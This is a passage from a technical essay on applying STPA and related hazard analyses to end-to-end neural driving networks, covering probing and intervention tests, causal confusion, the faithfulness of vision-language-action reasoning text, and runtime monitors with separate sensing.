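| Element and failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk number | After mitigation |
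|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise remover at low precision: phantom obstacles | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Attention over time: wrong forecast of other vehicles' motion | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Training data: new kinds of road user missing | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 | 54 |
| Image-processing network at low precision: road edges missed | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
| Trajectory planner: physically impossible manoeuvre | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
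| Training data: wrong labels or calibration | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | 40 |

Pitale and colleagues set the scores by expert judgement, and the ranking is sensitive to them. If another expert gave the phantom obstacles a detection score of 3 instead of 4, the product of their scores would fall from 252 to 189, ranking them below the outdated training data. Multiplying the scores also lets a frequent failure outrank a more severe one. A car attempting a 90-degree turn at motorway speed has the maximum severity of 10, but this failure ranks well below the wrong forecasts.

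The last column is weaker still, because all of its improvement comes from changing the detection score to 1, the best possible. Severity and occurrence keep their old values in every row after the proposed mitigations, which include added runtime checks. Pitale and colleagues report no test of how often the checks catch anything. In three of the eight rows, the mitigation should mainly make the failure rarer, not easier to detect. These mitigations are training a network to tolerate low-precision numbers, cleaning the labels, and adding recent road users to the data.

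They also draw a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. A traditional tree would show the end-to-end network as one node, but theirs adds branches for errors in the network's internal values and in its predictions over time. With the added checks, an accident in their tree requires at least two failures instead of one. This makes the system safer only if the checks don't fail in the same situations as the network.

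Pitale and colleagues acknowledge that both techniques have limits for AI, because a network's failures are matters of degree, the chain from cause to effect is hard to trace, and behaviour depends on context. Their own table still gives wrong motion forecasts a single occurrence score, although the failure should be much more common in a snowstorm than on a dry day. STPA, by contrast, requires each unsafe control action to include its context.

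*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which applies STPA to an AI coding agent inside a company, rejects FMEA on different grounds. It argues that FMEA catalogues the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that arise from their interaction. Pitale and colleagues make the reverse complaint about a 2025 STPA of advanced AI, which they consider less suited to failures inside large opaque models. Both complaints seem right, and an analyst can combine the methods by taking the unsafe control actions from STPA and looking for possible causes in a list like HySAFE-AI's. For the late brake, the analyst would ask whether the network in the car missed the lorry's edges because the developers had reduced its precision, then replay the same images through the full-precision version.

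### By role, without a location

The three divisions above locate causes in a module, a layer or an element. An analyst can also keep the Handbook's distinction between process model and control algorithm as a set of questions, without claiming where in the network either one is.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) provide suitable questions in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, although they wrote them for systems in which people are the controllers and the AI is part of the controlled process. They exclude systems in which an AI is the controller, but they define an AI controller's process model in passing as its understanding of the controlled process from training and fine-tuning. For the control algorithm, they ask whether the specification or implementation was flawed and whether changes have made a once adequate algorithm inadequate. For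 the process model, they ask whether the controller misunderstands the process, how the process responds to control actions, or the accuracy of the feedback.

A network's closest equivalents to a specified algorithm and its implementation are the training objective and the trained network. With these substitutions, the questions apply to the lorry as follows.

| Role | Scenario | A check that needs no view inside |
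|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm as specified | The objective penalises hard braking more than late braking | Read the objective |
| Control algorithm as implemented | The network brakes when it sees the brake lights of other cars, which agreed with the objective in training | Test with no other car in sight |
| Control algorithm out of date | The brakes have worn from 6 to 5 m/s², and the network still brakes at 43.3 m | Measure the car's deceleration |
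| Process model of the road | The network acts as though the gap were larger than it is | Vary the lorry's width |
| Process model of the car's response | The network acts as though the brakes were stronger than they are | Vary the speed |
| Process model of the feedback | The network acts as though a washed-out image showed an empty lane | Wash out the image artificially |

The worn brakes in the third row would cause an impact at 8.2 m/s. In the last three rows, "acts as though" describes the network's behaviour and leaves open what the network represents. Some of the checks are weak. For example, varying the speed barely distinguishes an overestimated gap from overestimated braking ability. Still, every row gives an engineer something to do within a week, and the table applies to both monolithic and modular networks.

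The roles are best understood as prompts, because they overlap even when the controller is a person. In Barrett and colleagues' worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chats. In one scenario, a supervisor does not realise that the agent has developed new abilities. Barrett and colleagues label this both a process-model failure and an inadequate control algorithm, and they emphasise that most loss scenarios involve several parts of the loop.

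Their framework applies to a driving network without adaptation if the analyst looks at the people around it. In one of their scenarios, a controller overestimates the AI and relies on it for something it cannot do. A driver who has watched the car stop smoothly behind moving traffic for months may assume that it will also stop for a parked lorry, and may look up too late. Dividing up the network's interior would not reveal this cause, nor would it reveal that the developers' understanding of the network predates a change in road conditions.

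### Robots that see, read and act

The same problem now arises with robots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes robot models that combine vision, language and movement in one network. RT-2, an early example, produces robot actions as tokens in the same sequence as words. An analyst has little basis for dividing it into a language module and a control module, because the same part of the program generates both words and actions. There seems to be no published STPA of such a robot model yet.

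The closest recent work favours dividing by responsibility. Khalastchi (2026), in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong*, draws on a three-year project in which engineers built robots from separate, replaceable experts for tasks such as recognising gestures or interpreting speech. He argues that engineers should preserve the points at which they can hold a system accountable, but that they can do this without keeping the old pipeline. The article is a preprint, and its evidence is mostly anecdotes from the project.

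In one incident, a host asked the office robot, Alice, to tell him when a manager arrived. About ninety seconds after the two men started talking, Alice drove up and told the host that the manager had arrived. Every part had worked as programmed. But the programmers had given Alice no record of why the host wanted the message and no way to reconsider delivering it at the last moment.

Khalastchi distinguishes two ways a fact can fail to affect an action. The system may never gather the fact, as when Alice delivered coffee along a freshly mopped corridor because she had no means of detecting a wet floor. Or the system may gather the fact, but the fact doesn't change its action. In his review method, TRACE, the reviewer changes one fact about a situation and follows it to the point where the system commits to an action.

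For the lorry, an engineer would show the network the same road with and without a lorry and compare the Brake commands. If the commands match, the analyst checks whether the lorry was visible in the images. This distinguishes a missing sensor from a network that does not respond to what its camera shows, and it works on any architecture. It does not explain why the network failed to respond to the lorry. Khalastchi also ranks logged commands, time stamps and changes of state as stronger evidence for such a review than attention maps or a model's own account of its reasoning, neither of which is guaranteed to show the real cause.

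### By phase of the task

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, divide the controller's mission into phases instead of dividing the network. Their controller is a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning for 20 million time steps, that flies a small delivery drone through a forest. The three phases are takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The developers train the network on the whole mission, and the analysts evaluate it one phase at a time.

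They then look for loss scenarios by experiment instead of reasoning about the control structure. The tests add sensor noise, hide up to half of the field of view, delay the sensor data by up to five frames, slow the actuators, and add wind of up to 40 mph. Delay is a sensible choice because the drone may fly at 15 m/s and must stay 0.25 m from obstacles. At 20 frames a second, it travels 0.75 m during a one-frame delay, three times the minimum separation. They use the test results to change the reward or the order in which the network trains on harder conditions.

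Unlike modules and layers, phases have an end that an observer can see. In the lorry example, the phases might be cruising, approaching, braking and standing still behind the lorry. Analysing the approaching phase would reveal UCA-1, and analysing the standstill phase would reveal the possibility that the car creeps forward after stopping.

Senczyszyn and colleagues found their phases by examining successful flights, and a flight that is going wrong may not pass through the same phases. They also describe the isolated tests as activating the relevant portion of the learned policy, but the network may not have separate portions for separate phases. If the same weights handle cruising and landing, retraining for windy landings could change the way the drone cruises. Their procedure rightly guards against this by requiring all the phases to be tested again after each round.

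### What the comparisons measured

Kou and colleagues compare five methods on nine characteristics, using ratings such as "weak", "moderate" and "strong". In their ratings, UniSTPA differs from ordinary STPA on three characteristics: it scales better, covers the whole life cycle, and handles learning systems "strongly" instead of "moderately". Qi and colleagues compare DeepSTPA with STPA on six attributes. In their table, STPA identifies hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively".

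The inventors rated their own methods, and neither table shows how many hazards a method found or missed. Qi and colleagues rate the time and cost of ordinary STPA, the baseline in both tables, as low, while Kou and colleagues rate them as high. Kou and colleagues also place STPA in the later phases of development, although Leveson and Thomas recommend starting it before the design is settled.

Qi and colleagues took their baseline from a 2021 study of an emergency brake with sensors, a controller and actuators, but applied DeepSTPA to a different, learned brake, so the comparison changes the system as well as the method. Kou and colleagues did not run a separate STPA on their highway function, so their statement about what one would have missed is a prediction. They also write that all current methods treat deep-learning models as black boxes, but they cite Qi and colleagues, who had drawn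 the layers of such a model two years earlier.

Qi and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because a diagram with more control actions produces more unsafe control actions, and so more causes and requirements. This is also the result's weakness, since any method that adds boxes to the diagram will produce a longer list, whether or not the new entries correspond to anything that goes wrong on the road. Two of DeepSTPA's five entries are misplaced causes.

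A proper comparison would give the same car to several teams, some using ordinary STPA and others an extended version, and check their hazard lists against failures that appeared later. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that different people working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Each method would therefore need several teams, since a good team could otherwise make a poor method look strong. No independent replication of UniSTPA, DeepSTPA or HySAFE-AI seems to have appeared by October 2026, and the STPA work of 2026 has not adopted their divisions. Senczyszyn and colleagues divide by phase, and the coding-agent analysis stays at a coarse level to keep its diagram readable.

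comma.ai's account of the filter that discarded most of its low-speed frames offers a rough substitute for such a trial, because it names the cause of a real weakness. UniSTPA's data-preparation stage would at least have prompted an analyst to ask what happens to recordings between the camera and the training run. DeepSTPA's development loops might have done the same, though its drawing of the layers would not. HySAFE-AI has two rows for training data, but they cover wrong labels and outdated scenes, and the discarded frames were neither. This is one case, chosen with the answer already known, so it counts for little as a test. Still, it is a failure that somebody actually found and fixed, and the published comparisons do not contain one.

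## Testing whether a drawn part exists in the network

An analyst who draws a box labelled "process model" inside a network is claiming that the network computes a particular quantity, such as the gap to the lorry, and that the network's braking depends on that quantity. The UniSTPA and DeepSTPA diagrams leave both claims untested. Engineers can test them because they can record and alter any internal value while the network runs.

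### The test, step by step

The analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough for someone outside the car to measure it, such as "distance in metres from the front bumper to the nearest stationary object in the lane" rather than "awareness of the lorry".

The next step is to check whether a probe can read the quantity. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which builds probes for a robot model, sets out the usual procedure. Engineers run recorded observations through the network without changing its weights, save the activations (the internal numbers) at each layer, and pair them with the true value of the quantity. They then fit a linear function to part of the data and check it on the rest. For the gap, the function is

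$$\hat g = w \cdot h + b,$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the fitted numbers, and *ĝ* is the probe's reading in metres.

The choice of data matters more than the formula. Neighbouring camera frames are almost identical, so if frames are split randomly between training and test sets, a probe can succeed by memory. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) holds out entire recordings for this reason. Drivers also slow down as they approach an obstacle, so in ordinary recordings a probe could estimate the gap from the car's speed alone. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) avoids a similar problem in robots by keeping the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changing only the object that the instruction names. The equivalent test for the car would use the same stretch of road and the same speed, with the lorry at twenty different distances.

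The third step is to change the value and see whether the braking follows. To make the probe read a new gap *g\** in place of *ĝ*, an engineer replaces the activations with

$$h' = h + (g^* - \hat g)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

With the lorry 60 m away and *g\** set to 40 m, a network that uses this value should brake at once. The engineer can also delete the information by removing the part of *h* along *w*, so that the probe gives the same reading at every distance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks internally, distinguishes deletion from activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Deletion tests whether the behaviour depends on the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce it, for example whether the car brakes on an empty road when its network receives activations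 recorded with the lorry ahead.

Interventions need controls because almost any damage to a network changes its output. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses two. The first removes random directions instead of the chosen direction, which should do less harm. The second restores the deleted information, which should bring performance back. With an older removal method, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion in two of three cases, so the harm was poor evidence that the network needed the targeted information. Two methods that remove information more precisely passed the random-deletion control in all three cases.

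The engineer must also choose moments when the old and new values call for different actions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) injected activations from one robot task into another and counted how often the robot followed the injected behaviour. In one model, the robot's movement resembled the injected and original behaviours about equally in 60% of steps, compared with 0.3% in another model. Changing the lorry's gap from 120 m to 100 m would give a similarly ambiguous result, because the car should not brake hard at either distance.

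Finally, the engineer repeats the reading and the intervention in the contexts of the unsafe control action. For UCA-1 these are gaps around 43.3 m at 20 m/s, then low sun, an unusually narrow trailer, and a wet road, where the limit is 60 m. Success in one context does not guarantee success in another. Pushing the activations in a direction that works in daylight may have no effect, or a different one, in glare. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats reading a quantity and steering by it as separate properties, and notes that the direction to push generally depends on the robot's current state.

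### Why a readable quantity may be unused

A probe shows that information is present at some point in the network, but later layers may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) demonstrated this in a language model. Deleting information about the grammatical relations between words cut the model's accuracy at predicting words by 87.0 percentage points, while deleting information about names of people and places cut it by only 10.8. This may be because the network had processed some kinds of information earlier.

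A driving network may contain information that its planner doesn't use, for several ordinary reasons. The image-processing layers may come from a general-purpose vision model that also registers a lorry's colour. The developers may have trained a display head to report distances that the planner never needed. Motzkus and Bernhard found that the most active features in a driving planner could differ considerably from the features that contributed most to its chosen path. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but contributed against the planner's chosen path, which went straight on.

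An intervention can also miss a variable that the network does represent. If the network represents the distance to the car ahead in two places, an engineer who alters one copy will see no change in the braking and may wrongly conclude that the network ignores distance. Motzkus and Bernhard found several features that respond to a car ahead and appear to hold partly redundant information. An intervention that doesn't change the braking therefore shows only that the braking doesn't depend on that location alone.

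### The test applied to the late stop

The network in the two-account example brakes at 28.9 m instead of 43.3 m, either because it overestimates gaps by half or because its rule triggers braking too late. A probe that reads out the gap can't distinguish these explanations if the network brakes late in every context.

Suppose the network does overestimate, so that its internal value is 90 when the true gap is 60 m. If the engineers fit the probe to true distances, the fitted probe multiplies the internal value by two thirds. It then reads 60 m, just as it would if the internal value were correct. The probe has undone the operation *T*, which was the only difference between the two accounts, so the engineers can't use its reading to tell which account is correct.

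The test becomes informative when the network fails in only some contexts. Suppose it brakes at 43.3 m in daylight and at 28.9 m in low sun. The engineers fit the probe only on daylight approaches and then use it unchanged in low sun.

| In low sun | Gap misjudged | Rule late |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading at a true gap of 43.3 m | 65 m | 43.3 m |
| Probe reading when the car brakes | 43.3 m | 28.9 m |
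| Reading the engineer must impose, at a true gap of 43.3 m, to make the car brake | 43.3 m | 28.9 m |

The last row is included because a probe fitted in daylight may be wrong in glare, so a reading of 65 m could be the probe's error. If the car brakes once the engineer has forced the reading down to 43.3 m, the same threshold as in daylight, then the network's behaviour, as well as the probe, supports the explanation that the network misjudged the gap.

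If a network brakes late everywhere, the engineers still need to compare its braking with a second decision, such as when it releases the accelerator. That comparison is weak evidence on its own because the network might use different image features for the two decisions. The engineers can check this by altering the internal value. If both the release and the braking shift, the two decisions share an estimate and can be compared.

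### Causal confusion

A controller's action sometimes depends on a different quantity from the one the analyst names. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. An identical network with the dashboard masked out drives well.

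Their symptom for the problem is that more information leads to worse driving. They reproduced it by adding the previous action to the inputs of simple control tasks and Atari games, and they point to driving results that an earlier team obtained in a near-photorealistic video game:

| | With the car's past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure on held-out human driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
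| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted human driving better but collided almost twice as often, so choosing a network by testing against recordings would have led to the one that drove worse.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concentrates on the most common form of the problem, in which the misleading signal is the previous action. The lorry example shows why a network would learn to rely on that signal. If a recorded approach lasts ten seconds at 20 frames a second, and the driver brakes once and holds the brake until the end, then repeating the previous frame's action matches the recording in 199 of the 200 frames, missing only the one in which braking should start.

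Observation alone cannot reveal this, because the light and the braking always occur together in the recordings. De Haan and colleagues therefore intervene, after training one policy that can run with any subset of its *n* inputs switched off, which gives 2ⁿ candidate explanations of the driver's behaviour. They choose among these either by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the policies act and comparing the rewards. In the car, switching the light on by hand and watching the driver would be enough.

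*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) puts the same distinction in symbols for a finished planner. *P*(*Y* | *S*) describes which plans *Y* accompany a perception state *S* in the recordings, while *P*(*Y* | do(*S*)) describes which plans follow when something sets *S* independently of its usual causes. The two differ when weather, traffic density or the way the data were collected influences both *S* and *Y*. The paper's audit compares the planner with a physical model that takes its inputs from the planner's own perception module, so I don't expect the audit to help when perception has missed the lorry.

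Researchers still treat causal confusion as an unsolved problem. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls it the most significant factor in how planners perform when they control a simulated car, and trains the planner on signals from its own perception outputs to address it. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where human drivers looked.

### The car's own motion as a shortcut

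Like the dashboard light, a car's speed and acceleration can reveal the human driver's decision. In a recording, the acceleration reading shows the car already slowing down because the driver saw the lorry. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a planner can perform with this information in open-loop tests, which compare plans with recordings.

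The study trained Ego-MLP, a small network that receives no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command. It compared Ego-MLP with UniAD and with VAD, another modular end-to-end model, and then corrupted VAD's inputs. The figures are averages over plans of up to three seconds on nuScenes, a standard set of driving recordings.

| Planner | Distance from the human path | Collision rate | Rate of hitting the road edge |
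|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, own motion in the planner | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, no own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, own motion in the planner | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| The same VAD, speed input halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

With blank images, VAD's object detection score fell from 45.5 to zero, but its planned path moved only 9 cm further from the human driver's on average. A diagram showing "detected objects" as an input to the planner would have described that network poorly on those roads. Artificial glare lowered the detection score to 41.7, while the collision rate improved slightly to 0.26%.

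Any competent planner told that the car is moving at half its real speed will plan to travel about half as far, so the sensitivity to speed that Li and colleagues regard as a safety risk needs more careful interpretation. The blank images are better evidence, but they do not show that the cameras were useless, because the collision rate rose by more than half with them.

The mix of roads in the data also matters. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the data consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. When they trained their own simple camera-based planner to draw a map as well, collisions in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, while collisions on straight roads rose from 0.40% to 0.91%. So perception helped in turns, where the planner needed it. A planner also needs perception to respond to a stationary lorry on a straight road, but a test set with few such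 lorries gives little evidence of whether it does. This is the practical reason to repeat the intervention in the contexts of the unsafe control action instead of relying on an average.

### UniAD's ablations

UniAD offers the best-known argument that a network's named internal parts contribute to its planning. Hu and colleagues ran an ablation study, training versions with some of the tasks left out. Adding tracking, mapping and motion forecasting lowered the collision rate only from 0.77% to 0.72%, and adding occupancy prediction lowered it further to 0.43%. They conclude that safe planning needs both motion forecasting and occupancy prediction.

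The same ablations provide evidence that the planner uses information that bypasses the modules. When the planner also received the overhead grid directly, its collision rate at one second fell from 0.56% to 0.35%.

Each row in these tables is a different trained network, so the comparison shows only that training on a task improved the plans. Learning to track vehicles may have improved the shared image-processing layers, and the planner may have benefited without using the tracks. To test whether the planner uses them, an engineer would take the trained UniAD, replace the lorry's query with whatever the tracker produces on an empty road, and see whether the planned path changes. The ablation tables don't include that experiment.

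Other results also weaken the case that these particular parts are necessary. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports a collision rate at three seconds of 0.43% for its planner, which drops UniAD's annotated perception tasks, against 0.71% for UniAD. These are again open-loop figures, so they have the problems that Li and colleagues describe. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested UniAD in a simulator where its plans moved the car, and UniAD scored 45.12. Training its planning part to rate candidate speeds against several criteria lowered the score to 40.50, but the same training raised it to 59.44 when the planning part had a separate query for each criterion. The paper attributes this to UniAD's planning part compressing the whole scene into a single query.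 If so, information about the lorry could be present and readable in the earlier stages and still not reach the decision.

### What recent work finds inside driving networks

Since 2025 several groups have looked for internal quantities without naming them in advance. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. People then label each feature by inspecting the scenes in which it is most active.

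Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, looked for such parts in a planner whose inputs are one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. Groups of features matched the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy and separated slow from fast driving. Because route and motion are inputs, this shows only that the network had not discarded them. A more useful test measured what the camera contributes, by running 9,000 images with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the route and the motion, though the proportions depend on how different the two chosen histories were.

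They then edited images to make pairs that differed in one respect, such as the state of a traffic light, and found features that responded consistently. Raising or lowering single features smoothly changed the planned path, including the amount of braking. But they steered each feature in the scenes where it was already most active. An analyst needs results from the scenes where the late stop happens, and the relevant feature may be barely active in those.

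Steering also doesn't show which box a feature belongs in. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) activated internal units associated with "up" and "slow" and changed how robots moved, in simulation and on a real arm. A unit that slows the robot might represent something about the world or the decision to go slowly. One way to tell these apart is to watch the feature while the action stays constant. A value that represents the gap to the lorry should fall steadily as the car approaches from 150 m to 100 m, even though the car isn't responding to it yet.

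Motzkus and Bernhard studied two planners that propose many paths and score each one. In one of them, GTRS, separate parts of the network score collisions, progress, lane keeping and obedience to traffic lights. They replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how much each score changed. Replacing the features for "car ahead" changed every score, including the one for traffic lights, probably because the car ahead in the recordings has often stopped at a red light. An analyst would not have drawn an arrow from "vehicle ahead" to "traffic-light decision". Given this result, the analyst should test the planner with a stationary lorry ahead and no junction in sight.

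In the other planner, iPad, removing the rear camera image did not change the features, and Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable influence of that camera on the output. A rear sensor connected to a network like this one would match the control diagram but have no effect on the braking, so the diagram's arrows into the network are also hypotheses.

The autoencoder can also distort what it measures. Motzkus and Bernhard pass the planner's activations through it, and it reproduces them imperfectly. The version they preferred, with 256 features, reproduced 99.5% of the variation and gave a driving score of 0.497. A version with 1,024 features reproduced slightly less, 99.2%, but scored 0.552. The small part of the variation that is lost evidently affects the driving, so an account of the features describes a slightly different controller from the one in the car.

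### Does the reasoning text drive the car?

If a vision-language-action model outputs "stopping for the stationary lorry", the sentence is good evidence about its process model only if it matches what the car does and the car's path depends on the sentence.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving agents with different inputs and found that an agent given no images planned about as well as one that reasoned in text before planning. The paper proposes that reasoning and planning are decoupled, with the plan depending mostly on written information supplied alongside the images. Reinforcement learning did not fix this. Like UniAD's ablations, the experiment compares separately trained networks, so it can't show whether a particular trained model uses the text it generates.

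Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four already trained models, Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a path from the edited text and the same images. One edit deleted the text, and another changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because any change in wording can disturb the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase from the effect of each edit. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when the camera images were blank. The distances below are averages over the whole path.

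| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blank | Path goes to the side the text states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

(Manalu and colleagues tested ORION on a different set of recordings from the other three.)

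AutoVLA's text agrees with its path in 89% of cases, yet deleting the text changes the path far more than reversing its meaning does. One plausible explanation is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could shape both the text and the path without either influencing the other. In Alpamayo-1.5, changing the content of the text shifts the path by up to 19% as much as blanking the cameras does, but the text predicts whether the path goes left or right no better than chance. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) states the general rule that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary for faithful reasoning but does not prove it.

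The agreement figures for the Alpamayo models may be slightly too low. Manalu and colleagues judged whether a path went left or right by where it ended, so a small leftward nudge on a road that bends right would count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's leftward and rightward paths ended about 7 m apart, which suggests that many of its cases were turns at junctions, and those are much easier to score.

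A small effect from the text can be good driving, because the images in these experiments still show the real scene. If someone inserted the sentence "the lane ahead is clear" into the car's reasoning while the cameras showed a lorry, the car should ignore the sentence. But the analyst wants the text as evidence about the process model, and a small effect makes it poor evidence.

In the lorry example, a car that continues at 20 m/s travels 128 m in the 6.4 s that Alpamayo's path covers, while one that brakes fully stops after 43.3 m. If the text determined which of these the car did, changing the decision in it would move the end of the path by almost 85 m. Rewriting the decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint by 2.1 m on average. That average includes many slow scenes and sideways movements, so it does not measure the effect for stationary lorries, but it gives no support for drawing the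 text as the controller's process model.

NVIDIA's training may be having some effect. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 have the same architecture, but Manalu and colleagues describe the R1 model they ran as lacking the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 received, although NVIDIA's R1 paper does describe such a stage. R1 responded strongly to only one of three ways of changing the decision and Alpamayo-1.5 to all three, but agreement on direction did not improve.

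In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove the object that each model had named in its reasoning, along with its shadows and reflections. In the cases they examined, the new text no longer mentioned the object, so the text does respond to the images. However, the new path did not always carry out the manoeuvre in the new text. Checking whether the text mentions the lorry is therefore a fair test of whether something in the network registered it, but a weak test of whether the car will brake.

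### Real interfaces and the routes around them

Some internal parts pass the test almost by construction. UniAD's occupancy map goes into an optimiser written by hand, which minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{coord}}\,\lVert \tau - \hat\tau \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat O^t).$$

Here *τ̂* is the network's path, *τ* the adjusted one, *Ô* the occupancy map at each moment *t*, and *D* a penalty for coming close to occupied ground. The two λ values weight the terms against each other. An engineer can mark the lorry's position as occupied and calculate how the path will move. Because the map has a defined meaning, rescaling it has consequences.

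A real interface can still be unsafe. Li and colleagues found that switching on UniAD's optimiser lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of hitting the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. An analyst can see the cause in the optimiser's formula, which has no term for the road edge, and this is a good argument for interfaces of this kind.

The network's own path, *τ̂*, has no such interface, because the planner also uses the overhead grid directly. Alpamayo has a stronger form of this feature. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* reports that the part that generates the path can access the language part at every layer.

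Developers keep these routes open to avoid losing information between the parts, but *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the perceptual information before it reaches the planner made driving in simulation substantially more robust. If the result holds up, a narrow interface would help both the driving and the analysis. The signals crossing it would still have no specified meaning, so engineers would have to probe them.

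### Labelling the boxes

Every box and arrow inside the network should carry one of three labels in the control structure diagram.

- **Specified:** the program fixes what the value means and where it goes, and an engineer can point to the code that uses it.
- **Tested:** someone has read the quantity with a probe or an equivalent measurement, changed it, and seen the action respond as predicted, in the software version that will be on the road. The label lists the contexts and the size of the effect.
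- **Assumed:** everything else, including parts with persuasive names.

Applied to the networks in this section, the rule gives the following.

| Part of the drawing | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD: occupancy map to optimiser | Specified | The formula uses the map directly |
| UniAD: tracked lorry to planner | Assumed | The ablations compare different trained networks |
| GTRS: "car ahead" features to path scores | Tested, in the scenes examined | Replacing the features changed the scores |
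| iPad: rear camera to planner | Tested, and no effect found | Delete the arrow, or retrain and test again |
| Alpamayo-1.5: reasoning text to path | Tested for influence only | Edits move the path, but the stated direction doesn't predict it |

A box marked "specified" can still hold a wrong value. For example, the occupancy map can miss the lorry. A "tested" box goes back to "assumed" after retraining, compression or a change of numerical precision, until somebody repeats the test. Repeating it takes little work once the probe data exist. A box tested only in daylight is also still "assumed" in low sun.

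How the analyst can use a box depends on its label. The analyst can place a constraint on a specified value, such as a maximum error in metres, and an engineer can check it. A tested value can support a constraint in the contexts listed on its label. An assumed box is useful for thinking of loss scenarios, such as the network losing track of the lorry in glare, but no safeguard should depend on it. If the only protection against UCA-1 depends on an assumed "obstacle distance" box being correct, the analyst should record the scenario as open and put the constraint on the Brake command.

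## Adding monitors and separate sensing around the network

A designer who cannot find a trustworthy distance estimate inside the network can add one outside it. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the network's behaviour while the car is driving and can reject or replace its output. If engineers write the monitor by hand, they can say what it measures and what rule it follows, so an analyst can treat it as an ordinary controller in STPA and trace a late intervention to its process model or its control algorithm.

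### Two monitors for the lorry

Suppose the network in the lorry example overestimates every gap by half, so it brakes at 28.9 m instead of 43.3 m. A monitor with its own radar has a process model containing only the gap and the closing speed, and it brakes if the gap is shorter than the car's stopping distance. When 40 m remain, the radar measures 40 m and the monitor applies the brakes.

To save the cost of a radar, the designer might give the monitor the gap estimate from the network's own features. This monitor would also overestimate the gap by a factor of 1.5, so at the same moment it would read 60 m and do nothing. It would intervene only when its reading fell to 43.3 m, at a true gap of 28.9 m, which is when the network brakes anyway. Engineers could remove a constant factor by calibrating the reading against measured distances, but this would not help if the overestimate appeared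 only in low sun.

The monitor protects against late braking whether the network misestimated the gap or learned to brake too late, although the radar does not show which happened. If the monitor brakes late, an engineer can find the cause in its log. A reading of 60 m at a true gap of 40 m means its process model was wrong, whereas a correct reading of 40 m with a threshold of 35 m means its rule was wrong.

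### Where the boundary lies

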